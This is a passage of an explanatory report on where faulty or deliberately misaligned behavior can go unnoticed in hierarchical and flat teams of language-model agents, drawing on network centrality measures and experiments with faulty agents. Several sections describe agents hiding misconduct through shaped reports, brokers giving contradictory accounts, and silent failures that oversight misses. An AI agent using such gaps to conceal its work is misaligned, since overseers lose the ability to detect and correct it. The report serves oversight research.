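# Where misaligned behavior can hide in hierarchical and flat teams of AI agents

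## What are hierarchical and flat agent teams, and what does it mean to hide in one?

A team of AI agents is a group of programs, each built on a language model, that share a task and affect one another's work. In a hierarchical team, some agents assign, check or reject the work of others, while in a flat team no agent has authority over another. The arrangement largely determines which agents see each piece of work before a person relies on it, and therefore where bad work can go unnoticed.

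### Agents and the channels between them

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when it has a role and tools, and software runs it in a loop so that it can act over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides the loop into three steps: the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools (for example, by running code or editing a file), and observes the outcome before planning again. An agent's principals are the people or organizations it acts for.

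Each agent works from its own context, meaning the text in front of the model at a given moment. Another agent's earlier actions affect it only if some trace of them reaches that context. The trace can arrive in a message, through a ticket system (a shared list of tasks that agents claim and mark as done), or through a shared workspace, such as a folder of code that every agent reads and edits. Reid and colleagues count all of these as links, since any of them can make one agent's behavior depend on another's.

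Such teams were still unusual in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, banks, online marketplaces and startups, and found that few had deliberately connected their agents to each other. Software development was the main exception, and most of the examples below come from it.

### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement is a chain, in which each agent passes its output to the next. Some of the customer-facing systems that Reid and colleagues describe are chains. A router agent reads a query and passes it, with all of the original context, to a specialist agent. Often only one agent is active at a time.

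In a hub with workers, one central agent, the orchestrator, divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Each worker carries out its part and directs no other agent. Claude Research, a search product from the AI developer Anthropic, follows this pattern. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, a lead agent analyzes the user's request, devises a strategy and launches several subagents that search in parallel.

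A layered hierarchy adds middle managers, which are agents that take orders from above, direct the agents below them and pass reports in both directions. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, built one to write a web browser. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a root planner that is responsible for all of the user's instructions and writes no code. If the work can be divided, the root planner creates subplanners, each responsible for one part, which it may divide again. Workers take single tasks, edit their own copies of the code and don't communicate with each other. Each worker sends one handoff report to the planner that requested the task, covering the work done and any concerns or deviations. The system ran for a week without human intervention and peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) per hour. Cursor has since used a newer version internally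 to find and fix vulnerabilities in open-source software, according to Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes fleets of agents as now part of the company's core product.

In a flat team, no agent assigns work to the others. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had sixteen agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, in a shared code repository with no orchestrator. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file to a common folder, and if two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control software forced the second to pick another. The agents had no other dedicated channel for communicating. Some had special duties, such as merging duplicate code or maintaining the documentation, but none could give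 another an order. Over two weeks, this research prototype produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build a working Linux kernel.

Cursor also started with a team of equals, but it failed. The agents coordinated through a single shared file, which they had to lock before changing. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three, and they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead, as Lin recounts in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Carlini's agents locked one task at a time, which may explain part of the difference. The projects and models also differed, so we can't tell from these two cases whether peers can run a large project.

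### Who can talk, and who can give orders

In a diagram of an agent team, a line between two agents can represent a communication link or an authority link. A communication link carries one agent's output to another. An authority link gives one agent the right to make decisions that another must follow, such as requiring a revision.

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) takes this distinction from MOISE+, a 2002 language for specifying organizations of software agents, and builds an experiment on it. The experiment compared two teams with the same five roles, worker prompts and tools, and communication links. The hierarchical team's Manager could reject a worker's output and oblige the worker to revise it, at most twice per run, while the flat team's Manager could only comment. The hierarchical team's Manager also reviewed the whole shared record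 after every step, while the flat team's Manager reviewed only the latest output, so the experiment did not completely isolate the effect of authority.

A team can be flat in its communication but hierarchical in its authority, or the other way around. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for an experimental feature of the company's coding tool, describes a team of the first kind. Any teammate can message any other by name, so a map of the messages may show a dense mesh. But one session is the lead for as long as the team lasts. It creates the tasks, can assign them, and combines the findings, and no teammate can take over as lead. The flat team of Agachan and colleagues is close to the reverse, because all work passes through a Manager that has no right to send any of it back.

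An authority link also doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the work. In Anthropic's feature, a teammate in planning mode must get the lead's approval before it starts to edit, but the software grants that approval in the lead's name as soon as the request arrives, without the lead reviewing the plan. The ordinary permission rules still apply to the teammate's later edits and commands, so a safeguard remains, but not at the lead's approval, where an organization chart would suggest it.

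Researchers use "flat" and "hierarchical" for different graphs in different studies. The flat team of Agachan and colleagues works in a fixed order, much like a chain. *OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses "flat" for seven roles at one level with a shared context, and "hierarchical" for separate layers that handle planning, execution and final checking. The survey *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sorts teams into five classes, and puts the simulated software company ChatDev under "hierarchical" but the similar MetaGPT under "team". Management theorists call a firm flat if it has fewer layers of managers, and such a firm may well still have a boss. Two results about "flat teams" may therefore concern different structures, and a reader has to check how the agents are linked before comparing them.

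### A team of seven

In our running example, seven agents have to repair an online shop's payment code, and a human reads only the final report. The same agents can be organized in three ways.

| Arrangement | Members | Communication links | Authority links | Agents between a worker's output and the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered hierarchy | One orchestrator, two middle managers, four workers | 6 | 6 | Two |
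| Hub with workers | One orchestrator, six workers | 6 | 6 | One |
| Peers | Seven equals who all talk to each other | 21 | None | One, or none if the author of the work also writes the report |

In the hierarchical version, each middle manager directs two workers, and the orchestrator deals only with the middle managers. In the flat version, an agent still has to write the report, although that job doesn't belong to any particular agent.

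An agent's leverage is how much of the team's final result it can change by acting badly. If the workers split the code evenly, a worker in the layered team writes a quarter of it and a worker in the hub team writes a sixth. The orchestrator writes no code, but it can alter all of the code by dividing the task badly, and it can change what the human believes about the code by summarizing it badly. A peer writes a seventh of the code and can also send a false statement directly to six colleagues. Leverage therefore depends on an agent's position among the links as well as its share of the code.

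Visibility is how likely it is that someone able to object sees an agent's bad act and recognizes it as bad. Suppose a worker removes a check on refunds. A middle manager that reads only the worker's handoff report may never learn of the change, and one that opens the code may mistake it for a tidy-up. Another worker might recognize the problem at once but have no channel for raising it. Similarly, Cursor's workers have no view of the larger system, so a harmful assignment from above could look to them much like an ordinary one.

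Oversight coverage is the share of a whole team's messages and actions that someone independent of their author checks. Suppose each of the four workers in the layered team makes fifty edits and then writes one report. If the middle managers read the four reports and nobody opens the edits, they have checked 4 of 204 items, or about 2 percent, even though every worker has a supervisor and every supervisor has done some reading. Real teams produce far more. Cursor's newer system peaks at around 1,000 commits per second, too fast for any human to read every change as it arrives.

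### What can hide

In this report, bad work is hidden as long as nobody able to object has recognized it as bad. No one has to be trying to conceal it. Much of this hidden work is silent failure, which raises no error or rejection when it happens. Three different things can hide in this way.

One is honest error. Reid and colleagues give an invented case in which a company chatbot asks a booking agent, in plain text, for flights to Sydney but leaves out the departure airport and class of travel. The booking agent fills the gaps with assumptions that usually hold and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Nothing in the request contradicts the assumptions, so the transaction goes through.

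Another is an unintended departure from the specification. Cursor's agents had instructions to build their browser from scratch, but they pulled in some outside libraries that they could have written themselves. Lin attributes this to an oversight in the instructions, and a later run that named the forbidden libraries corrected it. Such a departure is harder to notice than a crash because the product may still work well. Tests can miss it too, since they cover only what somebody thought to test, and Carlini warns that it is easy to see tests pass "and assume the job is done".

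The third is deliberate misconduct, in which an agent acts against an instruction in its context and shapes its reports, or chooses where to act, to keep the act hidden. "Deliberate" describes conduct here and implies nothing about inner experience. Reid and colleagues likewise say that an agent is planning when its outputs would count as planning if a human had produced them. Developers already look for conduct of this general kind. After each run of an experiment in which Cursor's agents rebuilt a database program, Lin and colleagues checked the code and the run by hand for cheating and shortcuts.

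An honest error, an unintended departure and deliberate misconduct can all leave the payment code missing the same refund check. They differ in how far an overseer can rely on what the agent writes about its own work. After an honest error or an unintended departure, the worker's report will often contain a clue, such as a line saying the check seemed redundant. If the misconduct was deliberate, the report may be part of the concealment, so the overseer needs an independent path, which is a way to get the same information without going through that agent.

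Most experiments on faulty agents create the fault artificially, which makes them a fair test of how a team copes with honest mistakes but only a partial substitute for a test of deliberate misconduct. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) uses two methods. One rewrites an agent's profile so that it produces errors stealthily, and the other inserts errors directly. The rewritten agents, which ran on models less capable than newer ones, sometimes produced no errors at all, and over time they lost track of the assignment and followed other agents' requests for corrections instead. Inserted errors appear reliably, but they have no aim behind them, so they do not become rarer when a reviewer is watching and need not come with a misleading report. These experiments therefore probably understate how long a persistent agent could go unnoticed, by an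 unknown amount.

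## How can the leverage and visibility of a position be measured?

An overseer can compare some positions in a team before any agent starts work, using only a diagram of the team's communication links. Sociologists have measured such diagrams since the late 1940s, when researchers at MIT studied how small groups of people solve problems by passing messages. Sociologists treat a group as a graph, with a point for each member and a line for each two-way link. Scores calculated from this graph measure part of an agent's leverage but very little of its visibility, so an overseer needs a different count for visibility.

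### Degree, closeness and betweenness

By the 1970s, many competing formulas measured how central a member of a network is. *Centrality in Social Networks* (Freeman, 1978) reduced them to three, each based on a different property of the point at the center of a star-shaped network.

The simplest measure is degree, the number of other members an agent is directly linked to. Dividing degree by n − 1, where n is the size of the team, gives the proportion of other members the agent is directly linked to. Freeman treats degree as an index of communication activity.

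Closeness depends on distance. If d(i, k) is the number of links on the shortest route between agents i and k, then

closeness of k = (n − 1) ÷ Σ d(i, k),

where the sum runs over all the other agents. An agent with a direct link to everyone scores 1, and an agent with a low score has to rely on others to relay its messages.

Betweenness, which Freeman had introduced a year earlier, depends on who does the relaying. For any two agents i and j, let g(i, j) be the number of shortest routes between them, and gₖ(i, j) the number of those routes that pass through agent k. Then

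betweenness of k = Σ gₖ(i, j) ÷ g(i, j),

where the sum runs over every pair that does not include k. If two agents have two equally short routes between them and k lies on one, k gets half a point. The highest possible score is (n² − 3n + 2) ÷ 2, which is simply the number of pairs among the other members, and only the center of a star reaches it. Freeman reads betweenness as potential for control, since a go-between can withhold or distort what it passes on.

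A cut point is a member whose removal leaves some of the others with no route to each other. Every message between the parts it connects must pass through it.

In the team of seven that repairs the payment code, each agent has six colleagues, who form 15 pairs. The scores are as follows.

| Position | Direct links | Closeness | Betweenness (out of 15) | Cut point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered team, orchestrator | 2 | 0.60 | 9 (0.6) | Yes |
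| Layered team, middle manager | 3 | 0.55 | 9 (0.6) | Yes |
| Layered team, worker | 1 | 0.38 | 0 | No |
| Hub team, orchestrator | 6 | 1.00 | 15 (1.0) | Yes |
| Hub team, worker | 1 | 0.55 | 0 | No |
| Peer | 6 | 1.00 | 0 | No |

In the layered team, each middle manager relays for as many pairs of agents as the orchestrator above it. The orchestrator joins two branches of three agents each, so it lies between 3 × 3 = 9 pairs. A middle manager joins each of its two workers to the other and to the four agents in the rest of the team, so it lies between 1 × 1 + 1 × 4 + 1 × 4 = 9 pairs. It also has one more direct link than the orchestrator. An overseer who watched only the orchestrator would miss two positions with the same potential to withhold or distort messages.

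The tie depends partly on counting all pairs equally. The orchestrator's nine pairs all consist of agents in different branches, and in a team like Cursor's such agents have little to send each other. The formula above also ignores the direction of reports and orders. *Betweenness centrality measures for directed graphs* (White and Borgatti, 1994) extends it to one-way links. Suppose we add the human as an eighth point above the orchestrator and keep only the upward links that carry reports. The orchestrator now lies between the human and each of the six other agents, for a total of six pairs. Each middle manager lies between its two workers and both the orchestrator and the human, for a total of four. The orchestrator is ahead again, but each middle manager still relays everything the orchestrator and the human learn about its half of the code.

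### Structural holes

Betweenness is a property of the whole graph, while the sociologist Ronald Burt looks at the gaps among one member's own contacts. His paper *Structural Holes versus Network Closure as Social Capital* defines a structural hole as a gap between people who attend to their own activities and not to each other's. Someone with links on both sides is a broker. Burt compares two managers, Robert and James, who have the same number of contacts. James's contacts all belong to one group, while Robert's are spread across three. Almost half of the indirect connections in the network run through Robert, whose betweenness is 47.0, compared with 5.2 for James.

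Burt's own index is called constraint. It is high when a member's contacts are few, closely linked to each other, or dependent on one central person. Let p(i, j) be the share of agent i's relations that go to agent j. The constraint that j places on i is

c(i, j) = [p(i, j) + Σ p(i, q) × p(q, j)]²,

where the sum runs over every third agent q, and i's total constraint is the sum of c(i, j) over its contacts, multiplied by 100. If each agent divides its attention equally among its links, the hub team's orchestrator scores 17, a middle manager 33, the layered team's orchestrator 50, a peer 56 and a worker 100. By this measure the middle manager is freer than the agent it reports to, because it has three contacts with no links among them and the orchestrator has only two.

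Burt is interested in careers and treats low constraint as an advantage for the person who has it, but an overseer has reason to worry about it. A broker can present different beliefs to each of its contacts, and can pass on information that is accurate, ambiguous or distorted, as long as the contacts never talk to each other. Suppose a middle manager tells the orchestrator that the refund code passed review, and tells the worker that no review was necessary. The contradiction can go unnoticed indefinitely, although a single message between the orchestrator and the worker would expose it. Brokerage is not itself a sign of trouble, since a team needs some agent in that position to coordinate the work. *Reassessing Constraint’s Meaning*, a later review of the index, also lists monitoring on other people's behalf among the useful things that brokers do.

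The opposite condition is closure, in which everyone in a group has links to everyone else. Burt takes from the sociologist James Coleman the idea that no one in such a group can escape the others' notice, and that the group can act together against a member who breaks its rules. Seven peers who all talk to each other have full closure by this definition, but whether they notice a broken rule depends on what they can see besides each other's messages.

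### What the diagram of links leaves out

Centrality scores depend only on who has a link to whom, so they leave out factors such as permissions. If one worker in the hub team holds the credentials to install new code on the live shop, it can do more damage in one step than the other five combined, yet all six have a betweenness of 0.

Centrality scores also don't measure authority. The two teams that Agachan and colleagues compared have identical scores, although only one team's Manager could require a worker to revise.

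The scores also don't account for when an agent acts. An orchestrator that divides the task badly at the start affects all the work that follows, while the same agent's closing comment may change nothing. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Topology Matters*, offer some evidence on timing from a different setting. They gave one agent a document with invented personal details and measured how many of those details another agent obtained over ten rounds of joint work. Most of the leaks occurred in the first two or three rounds, and the totals then leveled off. If bad information spreads in the same way, an observer who joins in round five will mostly see its effects rather than the spread itself.

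Betweenness also assumes that information passes from one person to another only along the shortest paths, as Freeman states in *Centrality in valued graphs*. Real agents may take longer routes. The assumption also makes the score sensitive to small changes in the diagram. If we give each of the four workers a direct line to the orchestrator, a middle manager's betweenness falls from 9 to 0.5, and the orchestrator's rises to 10. The scores change this much even if the workers never use the new lines and the middle manager has as much control as before.

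*A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality* describes an approach in which the basic questions about a position are how often traffic flows through it and how long things take to reach it. The answers don't depend on whether someone reading a report can compare it with what it describes, and this is the omission that matters most for oversight.

### A count for visibility

One can fill this gap by counting the readers of an agent's report who have an independent path to what it describes. The reporting agent must not control that path, so a log from a separate test server qualifies, but a test log that the worker typed itself does not. LibreTexts' *Betweenness Centrality* makes the equivalent point about people, that someone who can send a request through two channels depends less on any one go-between.

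The count depends on what the agents can read as well as on who talks to whom. The table gives the count when agents can only exchange messages and when every agent can also read the shared code. In both cases, the human reads only the final report.

| Report | Readers | Count with messages only | Count with readable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, on its own edits (layered or hub) | Its supervisor | 0 | 1 |
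| Middle manager, on its two workers | The orchestrator | 0 | 1 |
| Orchestrator, final report (layered or hub) | The human | 0 | 0 |
| Peer, to the others, on its own edits | Six peers | 0 | 6 |
| Peer, to the others, on a colleague's work | Six peers | 6 | 6 |
| Peer, final report | The human | 0 | 0 |

If agents have only messages to go on, every report in either hierarchy scores 0. Nobody can verify what a worker or an orchestrator reports, even though a worker has zero betweenness and an orchestrator may have the maximum. Peers' reports about themselves also score 0, but their reports about each other score higher, because anyone who hears that a colleague has tested the refund code can ask that colleague.

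Readable code helps the supervisors a little and the peers a great deal. It doesn't help anyone check the final report, because the report's only reader, the human, never opens the code. The final report is the weakest point in all three arrangements, including the flat team, where whichever peer writes it takes on the orchestrator's position for that step. More readers could check the report if the human opened the code, or if the author had to send the report to the agents who did the work. Those agents could each check the part about their own work, but they would also need a way to reach the human without going through the author.

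The count is an upper limit on visibility because it includes every reader who could check, whether or not they do. In Anthropic's team feature, for example, the software approves a teammate's plan in the lead's name, so the lead counts as a reader without reading the plan. A reader who does look may still miss the problem, for instance by seeing that a refund check is gone and assuming it was removed as cleanup. A high count also requires more reading time, which grows quickly with the number of agents.

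Distance probably reduces visibility as well. Liu and colleagues tested one arrangement in which six agents formed a tree much like the layered team. With the Llama 3.1 70B model, the agent directly above the holder of the private details obtained between 23 and 28 percent of them, and the agent at the top, two links away, obtained 13 to 15 percent. In a chain of six, agents obtained 22 percent of the details from a neighbor but only about 1 percent from the opposite end. Models have some training to withhold such details, so agents may well pass on ordinary work reports more fully. Still, the results suggest that the agent at the top of a hierarchy learns less about a worker than the agents in the middle do, which is one more reason to count independent paths and not just links.

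### Does centrality predict leverage among language-model agents?

The best evidence on a single agent's leverage comes from *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026). The paper found that a formula social scientists use for group discussions closely matches how language-model agents change their answers. In each round, an agent's new opinion is a weighted mix of its starting view, its current view and its neighbors' current views. The paper then adds one agent that never changes its mind. That agent's share of the outcome, which is close to a formal definition of leverage, is the amount by which the group's average final opinion moves when the stubborn agent's opinion moves by one unit.

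The share depends on position and on ψ (psi), the weight that ordinary agents end up giving to their neighbors instead of to their own starting view. For a group of N agents with the stubborn one at the hub of a star, the share is

1/N + ψ × (N − 1)/N.

With seven agents and ψ = 0.5, that comes to 57 percent. If agents weight all their neighbors equally, the paper's formulas give 27 percent for a stubborn agent in a fully connected group and 20 percent for one at the edge of a star. An agent with no special influence would have a seventh, or 14 percent. If ψ rises to 0.8, the first three shares become 83, 49 and 35 percent.

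Abedini and colleagues prove that this order holds for any group of three or more. Degree matches the order better than betweenness does. A peer has more leverage than a worker in a hub team, although both have a betweenness of 0. Their degrees differ, because the peer speaks to six colleagues and the worker to one. The paper's experiments with language-model agents placed attackers at the hub, at the edge and in fully connected groups, and the results supported the theory.

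If agents spread their attention evenly, the shares of a peer and an edge agent shrink toward zero as the group grows, while the hub's share never falls below ψ. Adding honest workers therefore dilutes the influence of a bad peer or worker much more than that of a bad orchestrator. When agents hold more firmly to their starting views, all three positions have less influence, but the agents also find it harder to agree. The hub's figure is probably too low for a team like the one in the running example, because the model averages everyone's opinion at the end, whereas a real orchestrator writes the final report itself.

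A well-placed sound agent can also improve a team's results. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) built seven-agent star networks in which six agents were faulty, meaning that they ran on a weaker model. With the one sound agent at the center, the agents' final answers were 87 percent correct on school mathematics and 94 percent correct on judging whether requests were safe. With a faulty agent at the center, accuracy was 13 points lower on mathematics (74 percent) and 60 points lower on safety (34 percent). The exact sizes of these differences mean little, because each task had only ten questions and the groups did not start from equal accuracy. *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which more agents in a network ended up with the truth when the stronger model, or the correct information, was at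 a better-connected point.

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, using a game instead of a work task. They placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks and had them play the naming game, in which two linked agents meet and each picks one of two words. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. No agent has an incentive to bring about general agreement, but in most cases the whole population settles on one word.

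The researchers then tried to overturn the settled word by replacing some agents with committed ones, which always use the other word. They measured the critical share, which is the smallest proportion of committed agents that flips the population in at least half of 200 runs. They placed the committed agents on the best-connected points (the hubs), on randomly chosen points, or on the points with the fewest links. They repeated this for four language models, eleven pairs of words and both directions of change.

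On the most uneven network, where a few agents had up to 100 links and half had only four or five, the median critical share was 2.6 percent with committed agents on hubs, 16.0 percent with random placement and 34.9 percent with committed agents on the least-connected points. On a network where agents had nearly equal numbers of links, the medians were 6.4, 12.8 and 15.4 percent. In every condition, the share needed on hubs was never larger than with random placement, which in turn never needed a larger share than the least-connected points. Results varied widely around these medians. The mean for hubs on the uneven network was 9.0 percent, more than three times the median. In seven cases, all with placement on the least-connected points, the word changed only when every agent was committed.

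The paper's figures also allow a rough check on why hubs matter. The best-connected 2.5 percent of agents had about 55 links each, against an average of 8.6, so together they held about 16 percent of all link ends. A random 16 percent of agents would hold about the same share, and the least-connected 35 percent held roughly 17 percent. The three critical groups are therefore almost the same size when measured by links instead of by number of agents. These are medians over very different models and words, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that the hubs' leverage in this game comes from how often they speak. Passaro and colleagues similarly conclude that when agreement first forms, hubs reach it slightly earlier, mainly because they take part in more meetings.

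The network's structure affected how many committed agents were needed to overturn the population's preferred word, even when those agents were placed at random. For Phi-4, one of the four models, they had to make up 28.8 percent of the population when any two agents could meet, but only 12.8 percent when each agent had four fixed neighbors. For Llama 3.1, the share rose from 23.7 to 30.7 percent. A safety test in which all agents mix freely can therefore overstate how robust a team with fewer connections will be, though not for every model.

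These results are limited evidence about working teams, for several reasons. The study simulated its agents from tables of response probabilities instead of running live models. Earlier research had extracted those tables from four models, including GPT-4o, that are all well behind those now in use. Choosing between two words is also a toy task, with no right answer, no report and nobody to check it. The committed agents acted in groups, such as 260 agents in a population of 10,000 (2.6 percent), whereas the worry in a team of seven is usually about one agent. Finally, the study ranked agents by degree, so it is a good test of an agent that talks to many others, such as a hub team's orchestrator, but a poor test of a middle manager, whose leverage comes from being the only route between a few agents.

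## Does a hierarchy or a flat team let more bad work through?

Experiments give conflicting answers. In one, hierarchies lost the least performance when a member was faulty. In another, a team labeled flat succeeded sixteen times as often as a hierarchy, and in a third the arrangement hardly mattered. Much of the conflict arises because the experiments put the fault in different places and used the same names for different graphs.

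### A faulty worker under a sound judge

The case for hierarchy comes from *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, in which Huang and colleagues made one agent faulty in each of six existing agent systems. They sorted the systems by the direction of messages into three structures, with two systems in each. In a chain, messages go one way only, and in a flat system they all go both ways. A hierarchical system has both kinds, as when one agent directs two others that also talk to each other.

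| Structure | System | Number of agents | Faulty agent | Agent that gives the final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | MetaGPT | 5 | Code engineer | Test engineer |
| Chain | Self-collaboration | 3 | Coder | Tester |
| Flat | Camel | 2 | Assistant | User |
| Flat | SPP | 2 to 5 | Programmer | AI assistant |
| Hierarchical | MAD | 3 | Debater | Judge |
| Hierarchical | AgentVerse | 4 | Solver | Critic |

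This way of sorting ignores authority. Camel is classed as flat, but its "user" is an agent prompted to instruct the assistant, and the assistant is prompted not to instruct the user. In terms of authority, the team is a boss with one subordinate. SPP is a single model that plays two to five characters.

The tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 ambiguous sentences to translate, and 80 judgments about which of two chatbot answers is better. Self-collaboration and SPP did only the programming problems. All six systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. The working agents had no warning that another agent was faulty.

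On a scale of 0 to 100, the fault lowered scores by an average of 5.5 points in hierarchical systems, 10.5 in flat systems and 23.7 in chains. The order was the same for both models and for both ways of creating the fault. Without a fault, the three structures scored within three points of one another, so a higher starting score does not explain the chains' larger loss. When the test was repeated with the Llama 3.1 70B model, hierarchies again lost the least, at 9.2 points when the researchers rewrote the agent's profile and 20.5 when they inserted errors directly. Chains lost more than flat systems with a rewritten profile (61.9 against 37.8) but less with inserted errors (35.1 against 40.2).

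Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' advantage to an agent at the top that receives several versions of the same answer. In MAD, two debaters answer the same question and a judge decides between them, so the judge sees a faulty debater's answer next to a sound one. In MetaGPT, only one engineer writes the code, so the test engineer has no second version to compare it with.

This explanation fits the results for individual systems better than the labels do. With GPT-3.5 and inserted logic errors, MAD lost only 8.5 points on programming. AgentVerse, the other hierarchical system, lost 23.2, the same as MetaGPT, which is a chain. The remaining three lost between 30 and 35. Even when 60 percent of the lines in every message from the faulty agent were wrong, MAD solved 47 percent of the problems, while MetaGPT solved 7 percent. Because there are only two systems per structure, MAD accounts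 for a good part of the result, and it differs from the other systems in making a second attempt at the same question.

An extra source of evidence can be a tool rather than another agent. Inserting logic errors cut Self-collaboration's score from 76.2 to 40.9, but inserting syntax errors cut it only to 75.6. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the external compiler that the system uses to run its code. The compiler gives the team independent evidence only of the faults it can detect, and code with a missing refund check would still compile.

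The researchers then tested two remedies on programming, in Self-collaboration and Camel. The Challenger rewords every agent's profile so that the agent can dispute what it receives. The Inspector is an additional agent that intercepts all messages and corrects any errors it finds. The table gives the scores for Self-collaboration, which scored 76.2 before any fault.

| Kind of fault | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
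|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten profile | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Inserted errors | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

With both remedies, the chain recovered 96.4 percent of the performance it had lost to the rewritten profile. The Challenger alone recovered more than 80 percent in either case, without adding an agent or a link. A chain whose members dispute bad work may do better than a hierarchy whose members don't, so at least some of the original gap between structures comes from the agents' instructions for handling a colleague's output. The Inspector adds a risk that its scores don't measure. It can rewrite every message, which gives it more influence than any other agent in the team, and the experiment assumed that it was sound.

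The main result rests on the same assumption. The first table shows that the faulty agent was always one that did the work, never the one that made the final decision. The 5.5 points therefore measure only how well a hierarchy tolerates a faulty subordinate, not a faulty superior. In a small side test on programming, MetaGPT scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager, which hands out work, and 26.8 with a faulty engineer.

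Another side test comes closer to a fair comparison of structures, because it used four agents in both arrangements and changed only the links. On the arithmetic questions, the accuracy of a star with one leader and three workers fell from 36% to 30% or 28%, depending on the kind of fault. The accuracy of a group in which all the agents exchanged answers with each other fell from 28% to 20% or 16%. Because the set has only 50 questions, the star lost just three or four correct answers and the fully connected group lost four or six, a difference that could easily be chance.

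### A damaged message with one route or two

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged messages instead of agents. They ran teams more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks, including shopping and administration on websites, repairs to real software, and multi-step office work. The agents ran on one of three recent models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and two sizes of Qwen).

The study compared three ways of connecting the agents. In the chain, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passes it to an agent that makes the final decision. In the hierarchical version, a supervisor instructs the worker, receives the evidence directly, and both verifies and decides. The flat version is the chain with one added link, which sends the worker's evidence directly to the decision agent. It is not a team of peers, because the planner still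 instructs the worker and the decision agent still makes the final decision.

When a message was damaged, the flat version still completed 53.0 percent of its tasks, while the chain completed 3.3 percent and the hierarchy 3.2 percent. The chain and the hierarchy did about equally badly because in both, the worker's evidence has only one path to the agent that decides, and most of the faults hit that path.

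The timing of the fault confirms this reading. When the worker's evidence failed to reach the next agent, the flat version's success rate was about 66.5 percentage points higher than that of either alternative. When the evidence arrived corrupted, the lead was 41 to 42 points. But when the fault affected the original request to the worker, or the information a tool returned to it, the lead was never more than 0.7 points. The two routes separate only after the worker has produced its evidence, so earlier faults affect both.

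The 53.0 percent therefore depends on the mix of faults. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main runs damaged the evidence after the routes had split, and the second route carried a copy made before the damage. If the researchers had put most of their faults at the request stage, the three arrangements would have looked about equally fragile. In a small follow-up where the fault reached every route, the flat version failed in all 18 runs.

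A fault in the worker, the kind Huang and colleagues studied, would also come before the division, so the direct line would deliver the worker's bad evidence unchanged. Because the direct line bypasses the verifier, it should help most against a go-between that loses or alters what it passes on. Protecting against a faulty worker requires a second worker or a way for the decision agent to look at the original source.

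Looking again can serve the same purpose. On the website administration tasks, agents collect information in a loop, so a team that misses one reading may get another. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 chain and hierarchy runs in which a tool's reply had gone missing. In 82 of them the worker later received another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. After the final handoff the agents had no further chance to look, and success in the chain and the hierarchy dropped to zero. When Zhou and colleagues tested remedies, sending a second copy of corrupted evidence repeated the error, while going back to the source for a fresh reading corrected it.

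The scores are also very low partly because the marking was strict. On tasks that depend on evidence, a run could fail despite a correct answer if the expected evidence had not arrived. In one example, a message had lost three required fields but was otherwise in order. The verifier accepted it, and the team answered correctly but failed the task. This standard suits an overseer, who needs to know that an answer is supported by evidence, but it makes the teams look less competent than a count of correct answers would.

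The result on silent failures is the most useful for understanding what can hide. The table converts Zhou and colleagues' rates for matched runs with full records into numbers per thousand runs.

| Arrangement | All failures | Silent failures | Failures with an immediate signal | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 946 | 176 | 770 | 18.6% |
| Hierarchical | 947 | 171 | 776 | 18.1% |
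| Flat (second route) | 321 | 166 | 155 | 51.6% |

The second route removed four fifths of the failures that anyone could have noticed immediately, but the number of silent failures per run hardly changed. An overseer would therefore be wrong to conclude from the drop in alarms that the flat team had greatly improved, or from the larger share of silent failures that it had become more deceptive.

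When a message never arrives, the decision agent can fill the gap from the other route. A message with missing or altered content still looks like a message, so an agent may accept it and never consult the other copy. These two kinds of damage made up 94.8 percent of the silent failures that remained in the flat version. In one set of tests, the flat teams completed every task, yet in 97.2 percent of the runs an agent accepted wrong evidence at some point. An explicit check of the evidence removed these errors. An independent path therefore reveals a fault only if some agent has the job of comparing the two versions.

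### Sound agents and a bad result

Both experiments described so far planted a fault. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) mostly left the agents as they were and tested whether a team follows its developer's specification as well as a single agent does. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, built two kinds of team and gave them twelve tasks in which a business goal conflicts with the specification.

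Ten of the tasks went to a simulated consultancy, whose managers, specialists and interns email each other. Each of these tasks is a client's request for a proposal, modeled on a case in which a US federal agency took action against a company. The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a project manager divides the job into tickets and coders approve each other's work. One was to write a program that recommends news articles, given that false stories attract more readers. The other was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, given that treating everyone is expensive.

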